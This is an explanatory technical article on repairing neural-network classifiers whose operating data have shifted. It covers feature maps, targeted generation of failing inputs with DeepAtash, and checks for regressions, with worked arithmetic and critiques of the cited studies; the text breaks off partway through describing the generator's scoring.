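# Repairing a classifier with generated failing inputs after its operating data have shifted, without breaking what it already did right

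## Why a well-tested classifier fails on inputs its developers rarely saw

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9, or film reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers collect inputs, have people label each one with the right class, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the network's answers mostly match the labels. These inputs form the training set. Developers keep a second labelled collection, the test set, out of training and use it to measure accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 60,000 training images and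 10,000 test images. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) reports test accuracies of 99.05% and 98.68% for two ordinary networks on MNIST.

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, usually brief and with new examples added to the data. It saves developers from training a network from scratch, but it changes parameters that the network uses for every input, so an update meant for one kind of input can change the answers on others.

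A test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. High test accuracy is therefore evidence of how well a classifier will handle new inputs only to the extent that they resemble data from that source. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) uses the term development-to-operation (dev2op) shift for cases where the data a classifier receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on, and its accuracy drops. The paper's example is a digit classifier that misreads a 5 tilted to the left because the training set contained too few such 5s.

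### The same model, 11 points less accurate

Suppose that inputs with one combination of properties, such as thin strokes and a leftward slant, make up 1% of the development data and 20% of what users send. The classifier gets 40% of these inputs right and 99% of all others.

| | Share in development | Share in operation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the combination | 1% | 20% | 40% |
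| All other inputs | 99% | 80% | 99% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the shares. It is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 99% = 98.4% in development and 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 99% = 87.2% in operation, even though the model still returns the same class for any given image.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove that for two groups of inputs, the change in overall error equals the change in the harder group's share times the gap between the two groups' error rates. Here that is 0.19 × 0.59 = 0.112, which matches the 11.2-point drop in accuracy. If the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, a change in their shares would not affect accuracy, and if users sent more of the easier group, accuracy would rise. A developer who notices that operational inputs look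 different therefore can't conclude from that alone that accuracy has fallen.

The weakness existed before release but was hard to notice. Of 10,000 test images, 100 have the combination. The classifier gets 60 of these wrong, along with 99 of the other 9,900, so correcting all 60 would have raised test accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Among 10,000 operational inputs, the same weakness accounts for 1,200 of 1,280 errors. The small number of test images with the combination also makes the classifier's 40% accuracy on them imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 would have held only ten such images.

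The 40% is an assumption, and a rare combination need not be a hard one. But there is some reason to expect more errors on rare groups, because ordinary training minimises average error and a group with 1% of the data contributes little to the average. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a misleading cue that agrees with the right label in the common group and contradicts it in the rare one. They show that the rare group's disadvantage in error never shrinks as the common group's share of the training data grows. They also tested TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, on simulated data with four groups. When two of the groups together made up 90% of the training data and all four were equally frequent in the test data, accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups and was about 31% on the worst one. Because this was a simulation with a different type of model,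 it supports the direction of the effect but not the particular numbers in the digit example.

### What belongs to this shift and what does not

In the digit example, only the frequencies change. Statisticians call this subpopulation shift, where development and operation contain the same groups and each group looks the same in both, but the proportions differ. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a medical risk model trained on data from academic hospitals, where a minority group makes up 10% of the patients, and then used in a region where the group makes up 30%. In practice, more than the proportions often changes. The thin, slanted digits that users write may also differ in other ways from the few in the test set, and then the measured 40% no longer applies to them. The DeepAtash paper also includes combinations that never occurred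 in development, for which there is no measured accuracy to put into the formula.

A new class is a different problem. If users start sending letters to a digit classifier, no answer on its list is right, and the developers have to extend the list. Changed labels are another problem, because the right answer for the same message changes when a company redefines which messages count as spam. Some old training labels become wrong, and it is no longer clear which old behaviour is worth protecting. Asiaee and Aryan also distinguish label shift, where the proportions of the classes change (more 5s, fewer 1s) but the inputs within each class look the same. Developers can correct label shift by reweighting classes, but here they have to attend to groups that may cut across classes.

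Adversarial noise consists of small changes to an input, often to individual pixels, that an algorithm selects because they change the classifier's answer. The result may be an image that no user would produce. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by altering a geometric description of the pen strokes in a handwritten digit and then redrawing it, which keeps the result closer to handwriting. A frequency shift comes from ordinary inputs, which people can usually read without trouble, and requires neither an attacker nor noise.

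Operators also cannot rely on the classifier's own confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer) to warn them of these failures. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports tests on unseen subtypes of known classes. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three image benchmarks and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. The mismatch may well be milder for combinations that were rare in training rather than absent.

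### Feature maps

A developer cannot tell from overall accuracy alone which combination of input properties causes failures, but can use a feature map to locate it. A feature here is a measurable property of an input that a person can understand, such as the slant of a digit or the number of verbs in a review. The map is a grid with one feature along each axis, and each cell holds the inputs whose feature values fall within that cell's ranges.

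DeepHyperion, which introduced such maps to neural network testing, measures a digit's boldness by counting the pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255. It measures slant as the slope of a straight line fitted through all the pixels that are not black. It then multiplies each feature value *f* by a constant *α* and rounds down to get the cell's coordinates, *x* = ⌊*α f*⌋. With *α* = 10, a value of 0.37 lands in column 3. The developer can then colour each cell by the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the map of slant against boldness for the digit 5, Zohdinasab and colleagues found a dark region where the strokes were thin and leaned left.

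The inputs in the map came from a search for failures, and the classifier under test had 99.8% accuracy on the MNIST test set. A dark cell therefore marks a place where failures are easy to generate, but it does not show how often the classifier fails on thin, left-leaning 5s that people actually write. To estimate that, a developer would have to fill the same grid with labelled operational inputs.

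The axes also have a weakness, because people have to choose them. Three of the DeepHyperion researchers looked through MNIST images, agreed on four properties worth scoring, rated 630 images by eye and compared the ratings with candidate formulas. The pixel count correlated with rated boldness at 0.67. No formula for smoothness did better than 0.05, so they dropped that feature. The fitted line correlated with rated slant at 0.43, so a cell labelled "left-leaning" only roughly matches what a person would call left-leaning. *TopoMap* (2025) also objects that choosing and quantifying features takes deep knowledge of the domain, and offers a fully automated way to divide the input space instead.

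### Repairs and what they can break

Once developers know which cell is causing problems, they can choose it as the target cell, the one for which they want new inputs. The most useful new inputs are failure-inducing inputs, which are valid inputs that the current model misclassifies. Fine-tuning the model on them is one way to repair it, where a repair is a change to a trained model meant to correct a given set of failures.

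An input is repaired if the old model got it wrong and the new model gets it right, and broken if the reverse is true. Broken inputs are also called negative flips. On a fixed set of inputs, the number of correct answers changes by the number of repaired inputs minus the number of broken ones, so accuracy can stay level or even rise while many previously correct answers become wrong. A regression is any loss of behaviour that was correct before the repair, whether measured in broken inputs or as lower accuracy on a group.

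Suppose that, in the digit example, a repair raises accuracy on the rare combination from 40% to 90% and lowers it elsewhere from 99% to 98%. Suppose also that it causes no new errors on the rare combination and corrects none elsewhere. On the 10,000 original test images, it corrects 50 answers and breaks 99, so accuracy drops from 98.4% to 97.9%. On 10,000 operational inputs, it corrects 1,000 and breaks 80, so accuracy rises from 87.2% to 96.4%. The original test set, held back before any shift, would correctly reveal the new errors, but it would also make the repair look harmful overall when it raises accuracy in operation.

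### Why collecting real examples is slow

Developers could instead collect real inputs with the troublesome combination and label them. Suppose they want 500 real failures. The classifier gets 60% of such inputs wrong, so they need about 830 inputs with the combination. It appears in 1% of inputs from the development source, so they would have to search about 83,000 of them. It appears in 20% of operational inputs, so about 4,200 of those would be enough, but those are available only once the classifier is already failing its users. A program can measure slant and boldness and discard inputs that lack the combination, but someone must still label the remaining 830 by hand to find out which ones the classifier got wrong.

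Random sampling finds far fewer failures when there is no feature to filter by. Guerriero and colleagues drew random samples of 200 from the MNIST test images, on which their more accurate network made 95 errors. The samples contained 1.9 errors on average. Their own sampling method, DeepEST, favours inputs that look likely to fail and corrects the accuracy estimate for this bias. It found about 45 errors in a sample of the same size when it used low confidence to pick out likely failures. Because this takes far fewer labels to find each failure, a developer with plenty of operational data should probably try something like it before generating inputs. But it can only select from inputs that have already arrived, and confidence is a poor guide when the classifier is confidently wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder image collection with 100 classes, Guerriero and colleagues found a high chance of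 error even at high confidence.

### From operational testing to targeted generation

Software engineers have long tested programs on inputs in the proportions they expect in use, a practice called operational testing. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) applied it to neural networks, to estimate a trained model's accuracy in one setting on a limited labelling budget. Guerriero and colleagues wrote in 2021 that drift between testing and use is more dangerous for neural networks than for ordinary software, because a network learns its behaviour from its training data and generalises poorly beyond them. The DeepAtash paper cites Guerriero and colleagues for the dev2op shift, which they call "data skew" and "drift".

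DeepHyperion, from the same year, spread its generated inputs over as much of the feature map as possible. DeepAtash, in 2023, instead searched for inputs in a single target cell. In a simulated shift, fine-tuning on half of the generated failures raised accuracy on the other half from 0% to at least 97%, and slightly raised accuracy on the original test set. Zohdinasab's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, extended the method to self-driving software and described the improvement as coming "without regression". This claim most needs checking, because average accuracy on the original test set can rise even if the classifier now gets some inputs wrong that it used to get right.

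The procedure that grew out of this work runs as follows:

1. Developers choose the target cells, from operational data if they have them and from a simulated shift if they do not.
2. A generator starts from existing inputs, called seeds, and changes them until they fall in or near a target cell and the classifier gets them wrong.
3. People or automatic checks confirm that each generated input is still valid and still carries the right label.
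4. Developers set part of these inputs aside as a generated test set and fine-tune the classifier on the rest, together with the original training data.
5. During or after fine-tuning, they limit how far the repair can alter other behaviour.
6. They compare the old and new models input by input and group by group, looking for regressions.
7. They measure the new model on fresh operational data and decide whether to release it.

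## Choosing the feature combinations to target, and simulating the shift when operational data are missing

A developer can target only combinations of features that are axes of the map. If a digit classifier fails on 5s with a gap in the stroke, but the map's axes are slant and boldness, the failures will scatter over many cells and no cell will stand out. So developers have to choose the map's features before they can pick cells to target.

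### Features that people define

Zohdinasab's thesis sets out a procedure for this based on open coding, a method from qualitative research in which people create categories as they go through the material. Several assessors look at existing inputs and the classifier's answers, and tag each input with the name of a feature and a value from −2 to +2. For example, a digit with a very thin stroke gets −2 for boldness. Assessors can reuse one another's tags or add new ones, and they take up to a minute per image.

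A small pilot comes first. For the digits, three assessors rated 30 images, with two assessors per image. They then met to settle ratings that differed by more than one point, and added rotation, which they had missed in the pilot. After that, one assessor per image was enough, and each of the three rated 200 more images.

The thesis counts two ratings as agreeing if they are at most one point apart. By that measure the assessors agreed on every image for boldness and for discontinuity (breaks in the stroke), and on 66% of images for smoothness. The measure is lenient enough that two people choosing at random among the five values would agree on 52% of images, so 66% is weak evidence that the assessors meant the same thing by smoothness.

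Each feature also needs a formula, and for the digits the assessors chose it by comparison with their own ratings. Zohdinasab and colleagues used three digit features and three film-review features in DeepAtash:

| Task | Feature | What the program measures | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Luminosity (boldness) | Number of pixels brighter than 127 | 0.67 |
| Digits | Orientation (slant) | Slope of a line fitted through the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
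| Digits | Moves (discontinuity) | Sum of the distances between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Reviews | Positive words | Words that an opinion lexicon lists as positive | none given |
| Reviews | Negative words | Words that the same lexicon lists as negative | none given |
| Reviews | Verbs | Words that a language-processing library tags as verbs | none given |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for. It is 81% for moves but only 18% for orientation, though inconsistent ratings may explain some of the shortfall. There is no such correlation for the reviews. The count of positive words is exact, but it may not reflect how positive a review is, since "not good" adds one to it. Zohdinasab and colleagues propose the verb count as a proxy for the complexity of a text, but it is not known whether readers would agree.

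Maps with two axes also hide any problem that arises only when three features combine. Each task has three maps, one for each pair of its three features. A digit that is hard only because it is thin, slanted and broken at once shares a cell with easier digits in all three maps.

### Features that a network extracts

Digits are simple enough for hand-made features to work, but Zohdinasab regards such features as impractical for photographs of everyday objects and proposes an automatic method, DeepTheia. It feeds each image to a network and takes the output of one of the last internal layers, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the two directions in which these lists vary most across the images of a class. An image's positions along these directions become its coordinates on the map. The network can be the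 classifier under test or an unrelated one, such as VGG16, a widely used image network.

Zohdinasab scored each map by how well its cells separate failures from correct answers. If the classifier gets a share *e* of a cell's inputs wrong, the cell's impurity is 1 − (*e*² + (1 − *e*)²). This is 0 if all the inputs fail or all succeed, and 0.5 if half of them fail. On generated digits, the average impurity was 0.028 with features from a well-trained digit classifier and 0.052 with features from VGG16. The three pairs of hand-made features scored between 0.031 and 0.083, so the automatically extracted features did about as well by this measure. However, features from a digit classifier with only 88% test accuracy gave 0.169, which is a problem for a developer who wants the map because the classifier is weak.

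Features extracted by a network are harder for the developer to interpret. Zohdinasab showed people four images from one cell beside four images from different cells, and in 78% of the answers they judged those from the single cell to be more alike. This is good evidence that a cell holds similar images, but it doesn't show what the images have in common. A colleague couldn't use a range such as 3 to 4 on the second component to decide which photographs to collect. When the features come from the classifier under test, the same image may also move to another cell after the repair, because fine-tuning changes the classifier's internal layers. To compare the old and new models cell by cell, a developer should keep the old network as the extractor or use an external one.

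*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) takes features from an image generator instead. Its system, Detect, uses StyleGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic images. Some of these numbers, called channels, each control mostly one visible feature, such as glasses or eyebrows. StyleGAN has 9,088 channels, so Detect first selects those that the classifier's output is most sensitive to. It then changes one channel at a time and gives the images from before and after the change to a vision-language model, which can process both images and text. The model judges whether the change is relevant to the classifier's task. For example, a change to the eyebrows should not affect a classifier that identifies glasses.

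The channels' effects overlap somewhat. Chen and colleagues cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for the channels, against 0.54 for another set of values in the same generator, and note that adding glasses can also alter nearby shading or the shape of the eyebrows. They also regard general vision-language models as unreliable judges for tasks that need expert knowledge, such as those involving medical images or dog breeds. A shift in frequencies is also difficult to measure because photographs from operation, unlike StyleGAN's own images, come without channel values. To count how often a value occurs in use, a developer would first have to find the channel values that reproduce each photograph.

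Features are easier to work with when they are named in words. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from trees of features that a domain expert writes. For example, the vehicle in front has a type and a colour, and colour branches into black, green, blue and a blank for any colour the expert left out. An image-editing model changes one named feature in a scene. A vision-language model then describes how the edited scenes on which the tested model failed differ from the originals. In one case, this description filled the blank under colour with "teal".

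In that case, the driving model was supposed not to accelerate when close behind another vehicle. It failed on 39.7% of the images in which the editor had made the vehicle green and 10.5% of those in which it had changed the vehicle to a truck. For green trucks the failure rate was 25.5%, lower than for green alone. In another driving task, the failure rate was 29.1% with changed lighting, 26.7% with changed traffic-light poles, and 51.3% with both. Failure rates for single features are evidently a poor guide to the rate for a combination, which is a good reason to measure combinations directly.

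For each feature, Mozumder and colleagues took 100 scenes that the model had handled correctly and edited each one ten times to get these percentages, so they don't estimate how often the model fails behind real green vehicles. The percentages also depend on the quality of the editing model, the vision-language model and the prompts, as Mozumder and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that causes failures may not have become more common, and checking whether it has requires operational data.

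### Ranking cells with operational data

Zohdinasab and colleagues write that developers can use information from operation to find cells that occur in use but are under-represented in the training and test data. They had no operational data themselves and give no rule for ranking such cells, but one follows from the arithmetic of the digit example. Let *p* be a cell's share of the development data, *q* its share of the operational data, and *e* the classifier's error rate on operational inputs in the cell. The shift then adds (*q* − *p*) × *e* to the overall error rate from this cell. Suppose a developer has 10,000 development images and 2,000 from operation:

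| Cell | *p* | *q* | *q*/*p* | *q* − *p* | *e* | Extra errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% (100 images) | 20% (400 images) | 20 | 19 points | 60% | 1,140 |
| B | 0.02% (2 images) | 0.5% (10 images) | 25 | 0.48 points | 80% | 38 |
| C | 30% (3,000 images) | 45% (900 images) | 1.5 | 15 points | 1% | 15 |

Ranking by the ratio *q*/*p* puts B first, although B affects few users and its ratio is based on two development images. Three more images there would lower the ratio to 10. Ranking by the difference *q* − *p* puts C ahead of B, although the classifier is nearly always right in C. Ranking by the number of extra errors puts A first by a wide margin. This is probably the best single criterion, unless some errors do much more harm than others. A high ratio is still useful to know because it means the development data contain little evidence about the cell.

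A program can compute *p* and *q* without labels. Only *e* requires labelled operational inputs, so it makes sense to compute *q* − *p* and *q*/*p* for all cells first, then label a small random sample from those that stand out. Methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled data are not a safe substitute for this labelling. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on subpopulation-shift datasets in which a misleading attribute correlates strongly with the class. The problem did not appear when the groups were the categories of an image collection, where the average rank correlation in each category was between 0.64 and 0.79. A developer with a new operational dataset will rarely know which of these situations applies.

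The class of an input complicates the count. Zohdinasab and colleagues worked with one class per task, the digit 5 and positive reviews. Unlabelled operational inputs have only a predicted class, and the prediction is least reliable in the cells that matter. A 5 misread as a 3 would be counted on the map for 3s. The simplest remedy is to put all classes on one map for the first pass and separate them once some labels are available.

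A finer grid leaves fewer operational inputs in each cell. The maps in Zohdinasab's experiments have up to 25 divisions per feature, or 625 cells for two features, so 2,000 operational inputs would average about three per cell. A developer with so little data needs larger cells or has to merge neighbouring ones, and either way each cell mixes inputs that differ more from each other.

### How many failures make a cell a reliable target

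Zohdinasab shades each cell by its average misbehaviour probability. For a classifier, this is the proportion of the cell's inputs that it misclassifies in each run of the generator, averaged over the runs.

A ratio based on a handful of inputs can be far off, so the thesis also uses the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for a proportion. For *k* failures among *n* inputs, with *r* = *k*/*n*, the lower bound of the interval is

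*L* = [*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A cell counts as producing failures with high confidence if its average misbehaviour probability is above 0.8 and *L* is above 0.65.

A cell with 18 failures in 20 inputs has *r* = 0.9 and *L* = (0.9 + 0.096 − 0.163)/1.192 ≈ 0.70, so it passes the 0.65 threshold. A cell with 5 failures in 5 inputs does not pass, because *L* = (1 + 0.384 − 0.384)/1.768 ≈ 0.57. When every input fails, the formula reduces to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which first exceeds 0.65 at eight inputs. A cell with 17 failures in 20 inputs falls just short, with a lower bound of 0.64.

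The interval assumes that the inputs are independent and equally likely to fail. This is reasonable for a random sample of operational inputs from one cell, but not for generated inputs, because many descend from the same seeds and the search favours those that fail. Twenty variants of one odd-looking 5 are closer to one observation than to 20, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Averaging the failure ratios over runs can also mislead, because each run counts equally however few inputs it puts into the cell. If one run puts in a single failing input and another puts in 19, of which 10 fail, the average of the two ratios is 0.76, while the pooled ratio is 11 in 20, or 0.55.

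### Dark, grey and white targets

Zohdinasab and colleagues had no operational data, so they simulated a user's choice of target using maps from DeepHyperion, their earlier generator. A dark target is a cell that passes both thresholds. It represents a known weakness that the user wants more examples of. A grey target is a cell that has inputs on the map and a misbehaviour probability of at most 0.8. It represents a region where the user expects the classifier to work and wants to see whether it can fail. A white target is an empty cell, for a user who needs examples of a missing combination or wants to find out whether that combination is possible.

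These definitions give odd results for some cells. The cell with 5 failures in 5 inputs is too uncertain to be dark and fails too often to be grey, so it can never become a target. A cell where three quarters of the inputs fail is grey, even though the paper describes grey cells as ones where the classifier generally behaves correctly.

Since the shift concerns combinations that are scarce in development, a dark or grey target must hold fewer inputs than the average cell. The researchers picked at random among the cells that qualified. White targets are empty cells, which may be impossible to fill, so the researchers chose them near covered cells. This makes the targets more likely to be feasible, but it also limits the experiment to combinations close to those DeepHyperion had already reached. With three pairs of features and three types of target, each task had nine target cells.

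The filter uses the number of inputs DeepHyperion generated for each combination, but it should use the number of training and test images, because those determine whether the combination was scarce in development. A cell can be sparse on DeepHyperion's map and well filled in MNIST, or the other way round. Zohdinasab could easily have checked for such mismatches, because an earlier chapter of the thesis compares maps of generated inputs with maps of the training set to count the cells that only the generator fills.

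The more serious gap is the lack of evidence that any of the targets is common among the users of a real system. Zohdinasab and colleagues simulate the shift by naming a cell and supposing that it has become frequent, but they have no operational sample in which it is frequent. They therefore cannot measure a drop in operational accuracy before the repair or a recovery after it. They list the choice of targets as a threat to validity and respond by covering all three types. This helps address the worry that the method works only in dark cells, but it does not show how frequent any target is in operation. The design is a sound test of whether a generator can reach a requested cell, which is what most of the paper's experiments measure.

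### Other ways to simulate the shift

A fuller simulation makes a combination scarce in the training data and common in separate test data. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, came close to this at Fujitsu. They divided 10,186 images of cars in seven classes into training, validation, repair and test data. To create what they call pseudo-drift, they sharply cut the share of images showing a car from the front or back in the training data and raised it in the repair data. This imitates a kind of image that is rare at first and later becomes frequent. For comparison, they also tested their repair method, which changes a small number of the network's weights, on the same kind of image without drift.

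These images are real and already labelled, so no one has to check that they still show valid cars, as they would with generated inputs. But Nakagawa and colleagues report neither the old share nor the new one, so readers can't tell how strong the drift was or recreate it. The front and back views in the repair data also come from the same collection as the few in the training data, whereas in operation a new camera angle might well bring new lighting or new car models.

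*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same idea more systematically. It selects one attribute of the training images, such as colour, and controls how often each value occurs. In "low data drift" some values are rare in training, and in "unseen data shift" they are absent. In "spurious correlation" the attribute is correlated with the class, as when every square is red and every heart is blue. The test data contain every combination of values equally often. Low data drift is most similar to the case of the thin, slanted digits. An even test set makes results comparable between studies, but it is a convention and does not predict what users will send. With 20 combinations, each makes up 5% of the test set, however often it occurs in operation.

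Most public benchmarks for subpopulation shift rely on a spurious correlation. They form groups from the class and one or more misleading attributes, as *ProME* (2026) describes. A standard example is CelebA, a collection of face photographs with so few blond men that models trained to recognise blond hair typically learn to use gender as a cue, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). These benchmarks only partly fit the present problem. A blond man is hard for such a model to classify because the cue suggests the wrong answer, whereas a thin, slanted 5 may be hard simply because the network was trained on few similar examples. In that case, a method that removes misleading cues would not help.

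Other researchers withhold a combination from training entirely. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) modifies CelebA so that the blond men never wear glasses in the training and validation images and always wear them in the test images. In its version of coloured MNIST, the minority group is rotated by 90° in both the validation and test sets, so a developer could notice the problem before release. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes NICO++, a benchmark that tests models on unseen pairings of object and attribute, such as a cat in autumn or a dog on water. Withholding a combination makes clear what the model has not seen, but it is the extreme case, equivalent to a white cell. Many operational shifts will start from a few examples instead of none.

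An experiment in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) is more directly relevant to repair. The researchers removed the minority groups from the data used to train a network's internal features, then retrained its last layer. Performance dropped for both methods they compared. One explanation is that a network not trained on a combination lacks the internal features to recognise it, and retraining only the last layer can do little to fix that. But removing the groups also made the misleading cue almost perfectly reliable in the remaining data, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

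Resampling the test set is much less work. The developer leaves the model unchanged and draws extra test inputs from a chosen cell until that cell makes up the desired share of the set. Accuracy on the resampled set estimates what to expect if only the shares changed. Averaging the accuracies in each cell, weighted by the new shares, gives the same figure without resampling. Resampling adds no information about the cell itself. If the test set has ten thin, left-leaning digits and they are to make up 20% of a set of 10,000, each will appear about 200 times, but the estimate for that cell will still be based on only ten images. The method can't be used for an empty cell, which has no inputs to draw.

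Synthetic corruption adds blur or noise to existing images or changes their brightness, as in the benchmark ImageNet-C. The experimenter controls the severity exactly, and the old label normally still holds. But corruption alters the appearance of every group and leaves each group's share of the data unchanged, which is nearly the reverse of a frequency shift. Mozumder and colleagues also object that such global changes capture little of the variation in what a scene contains. Corruption is the right test if the camera used in operation is worse, but it provides hardly any evidence about slanted digits.

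Some benchmarks use a real shift, so nobody has to invent its size. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the training data come from three hospitals and the test data from a fourth, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* explains. But hospitals differ in how they stain slides and collect samples, so several features may change together, and a developer cannot tell from a fall in accuracy which of them to target.

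| Design | Target combination in training | Target combination at test | Inputs | Can a drop be traced to the combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell on a generator's map (Zohdinasab and colleagues) | Not counted | No operational sample | Generated | There is no operational drop to trace |
| Changed share (Nakagawa and colleagues) | Scarce, share not given | Test share not given | Real | Yes, by comparison with the run without drift |
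| Withheld combination | Absent | As common as the designer wants | Real or transformed | Yes |
| Resampled test set | As it was | As common as the designer wants | Real, with repeats | Yes, if the cell has enough images |
| Synthetic corruption | As it was | As it was | Altered | No, only to the corruption |
| New site | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured | Real | Rarely |

The most convincing test of a repair that uses generated inputs, short of real operation, would change the target cell's share of the data and hold back real examples from that cell. The experimenter would find all the real 5s in the cell, leave a small, stated number in the training set, and keep the rest as the operational sample. They would then fine-tune the classifier on generated inputs and measure its accuracy on the held-back images to see whether the repair carries over to handwritten digits. MNIST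 has about 5,400 training images of the digit 5. If 4% of them fell in the cell, about 200 would be available, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 2 points. Zohdinasab and colleagues had the generator but no such sample. Nakagawa and colleagues had real images of the target group but also used them for the repair.

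## Generating failing inputs that have the target features

Once a developer has chosen a target cell, they need inputs that fall in it, that the classifier gets wrong, and that are not near copies of one another. Random changes to existing inputs seldom produce them, since the target may be one of 625 cells. DeepAtash, the generator Zohdinasab and colleagues built for this task, uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a group of candidate inputs, changes them at random, scores the results, and carries the best ones into the next round.

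### How DeepAtash changes an input

Like DeepHyperion, DeepAtash changes a simplified description of the input, called an input model, instead of changing pixels directly. It then rebuilds the input from the changed model.

For digits, the tracing program Potrace converts the image into an outline of Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. DeepAtash slightly moves one randomly chosen control point, and drawing software turns the outline back into a 28 by 28 pixel image. Each move bends a small part of the stroke, so a visible change in slant or boldness usually takes many rounds.

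For reviews, the input model is the sequence of words, each with a positive, negative or neutral polarity. Words that the opinion lexicon does not list are neutral. DeepAtash can replace a word with a synonym, add "and" plus a synonym after an adjective ("a moving film" becomes "a moving and touching film"), or duplicate a sentence. None of these changes deletes anything, so the search can raise the number of verbs or positive words much more easily than it can lower it. A target cell with fewer verbs than the seeds is therefore probably hard to reach.

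After each change, DeepAtash checks whether the input has moved too far from its seed. If it has, DeepAtash discards it and changes the parent again. For digits, the Euclidean distance from the seed (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) must be above 0 and below 2. Pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1 here, because on a scale of 0 to 255 such a difference would be invisible. A distance of 2 then corresponds to four pixels switching from black to white, or 16 pixels changing by half the range. For reviews, the number of sentiment words may differ from the seed's by at most five. These limits are meant to keep the seed's label correct for the changed input, but they also keep the search close to its seeds, so DeepAtash is unlikely to reach a target cell that has no seed nearby.

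### One run, step by step

With the settings that Zohdinasab and colleagues used, a run goes as follows:

1. **Seeds.** The developer supplies the target cell and a pool of seeds. For digits, the pool held 800 test images of the digit 5. For reviews, it held 1,000 positive test reviews whose features were already close to the target. DeepAtash draws 100 seeds as its first population and creates an empty archive for the best inputs it finds.
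2. **Mutation.** It copies every member of the population and changes each copy, which gives 100 offspring.
3. **Replacement of the worst.** It picks a random number from 1 to 10 and replaces that many of the worst members of the population with new ones made from seeds not yet in use. This helps when the search is stuck among similar candidates.
4. **Evaluation.** It scores the population and the offspring.
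5. **Archive update.** Inputs in the target cell or directly beside it enter the archive while there is room, which means up to 81 digits or 42 reviews. When the archive is full, a new input has to beat the worst one there. The input nearer the target wins. If they are equally near, the one closer to failure wins, and if they also tie on that, the one that differs more from the rest of the archive wins.
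6. **Selection.** It keeps the best 100 candidates as the next population and goes back to step 2.
7. **Final filter.** After an hour it removes every input in the archive that the classifier gets right.

The archive rules give closeness to the target cell priority over whether the classifier fails. A correctly read digit in the target cell can therefore replace a misread digit from the next cell, even though the final filter will delete the correctly read one. This priority is reasonable if the developer cares mainly about the exact cell, but it can leave fewer failing inputs for cells where the classifier is usually right.

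The choice of seeds matters more. The review classifier has a test accuracy of 88.19%, so if the seeds are typical, it already gets about 120 of the 1,000 wrong. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report removing these. A slightly edited copy of such a review counts as a generated failure, which makes failures easier to generate. The digit classifier, at 99.11%, would misread only about seven of its 800 seeds. Both sets of seeds also come from the original test sets, so a developer who fine-tunes a classifier on the edited copies can no longer treat its test set as fully independent.

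### The three scores

The score for distance to the target counts cells. Suppose the target range for feature *i* runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, its width is *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ, and the input has the value *f*ᵢ. With ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up", the distance along that feature is

- *d*ᵢ = ⌈(*l*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ⌉ if *f*ᵢ is below *l*ᵢ,
- *d*ᵢ = 0 if *f*ᵢ is at least *l*ᵢ and below *u*ᵢ,
- *d*ᵢ = 1 if *f*ᵢ equals *u*ᵢ,
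- *d*ᵢ = ⌈(*f*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ⌉ if *f*ᵢ is above *u*ᵢ.

The total distance is the sum of the distances for each feature, and the search is meant to minimize it. In the paper's example, the target cell is [2:6] by [6:8] and the candidate has the values 8 and 3, so its distance is ⌈(8 − 6)/4⌉ + ⌈(6 − 3)/2⌉ = 1 + 2 = 3.

Because of the rounding, a candidate can get much closer to the cell without any change in its score. On the feature with the range [2:6], the values 6.1 and 10 both have a distance of 1, so the search does not favour 6.1, although one more small change might bring it into the cell. A diagonal neighbour has a distance of 2, so the archive accepts inputs only from the target cell and the four cells that share a side with it.

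The score for closeness to failure is the classifier's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class:

*m*(*x*) = *p*_right(*x*) − max *p*_other(*x*).

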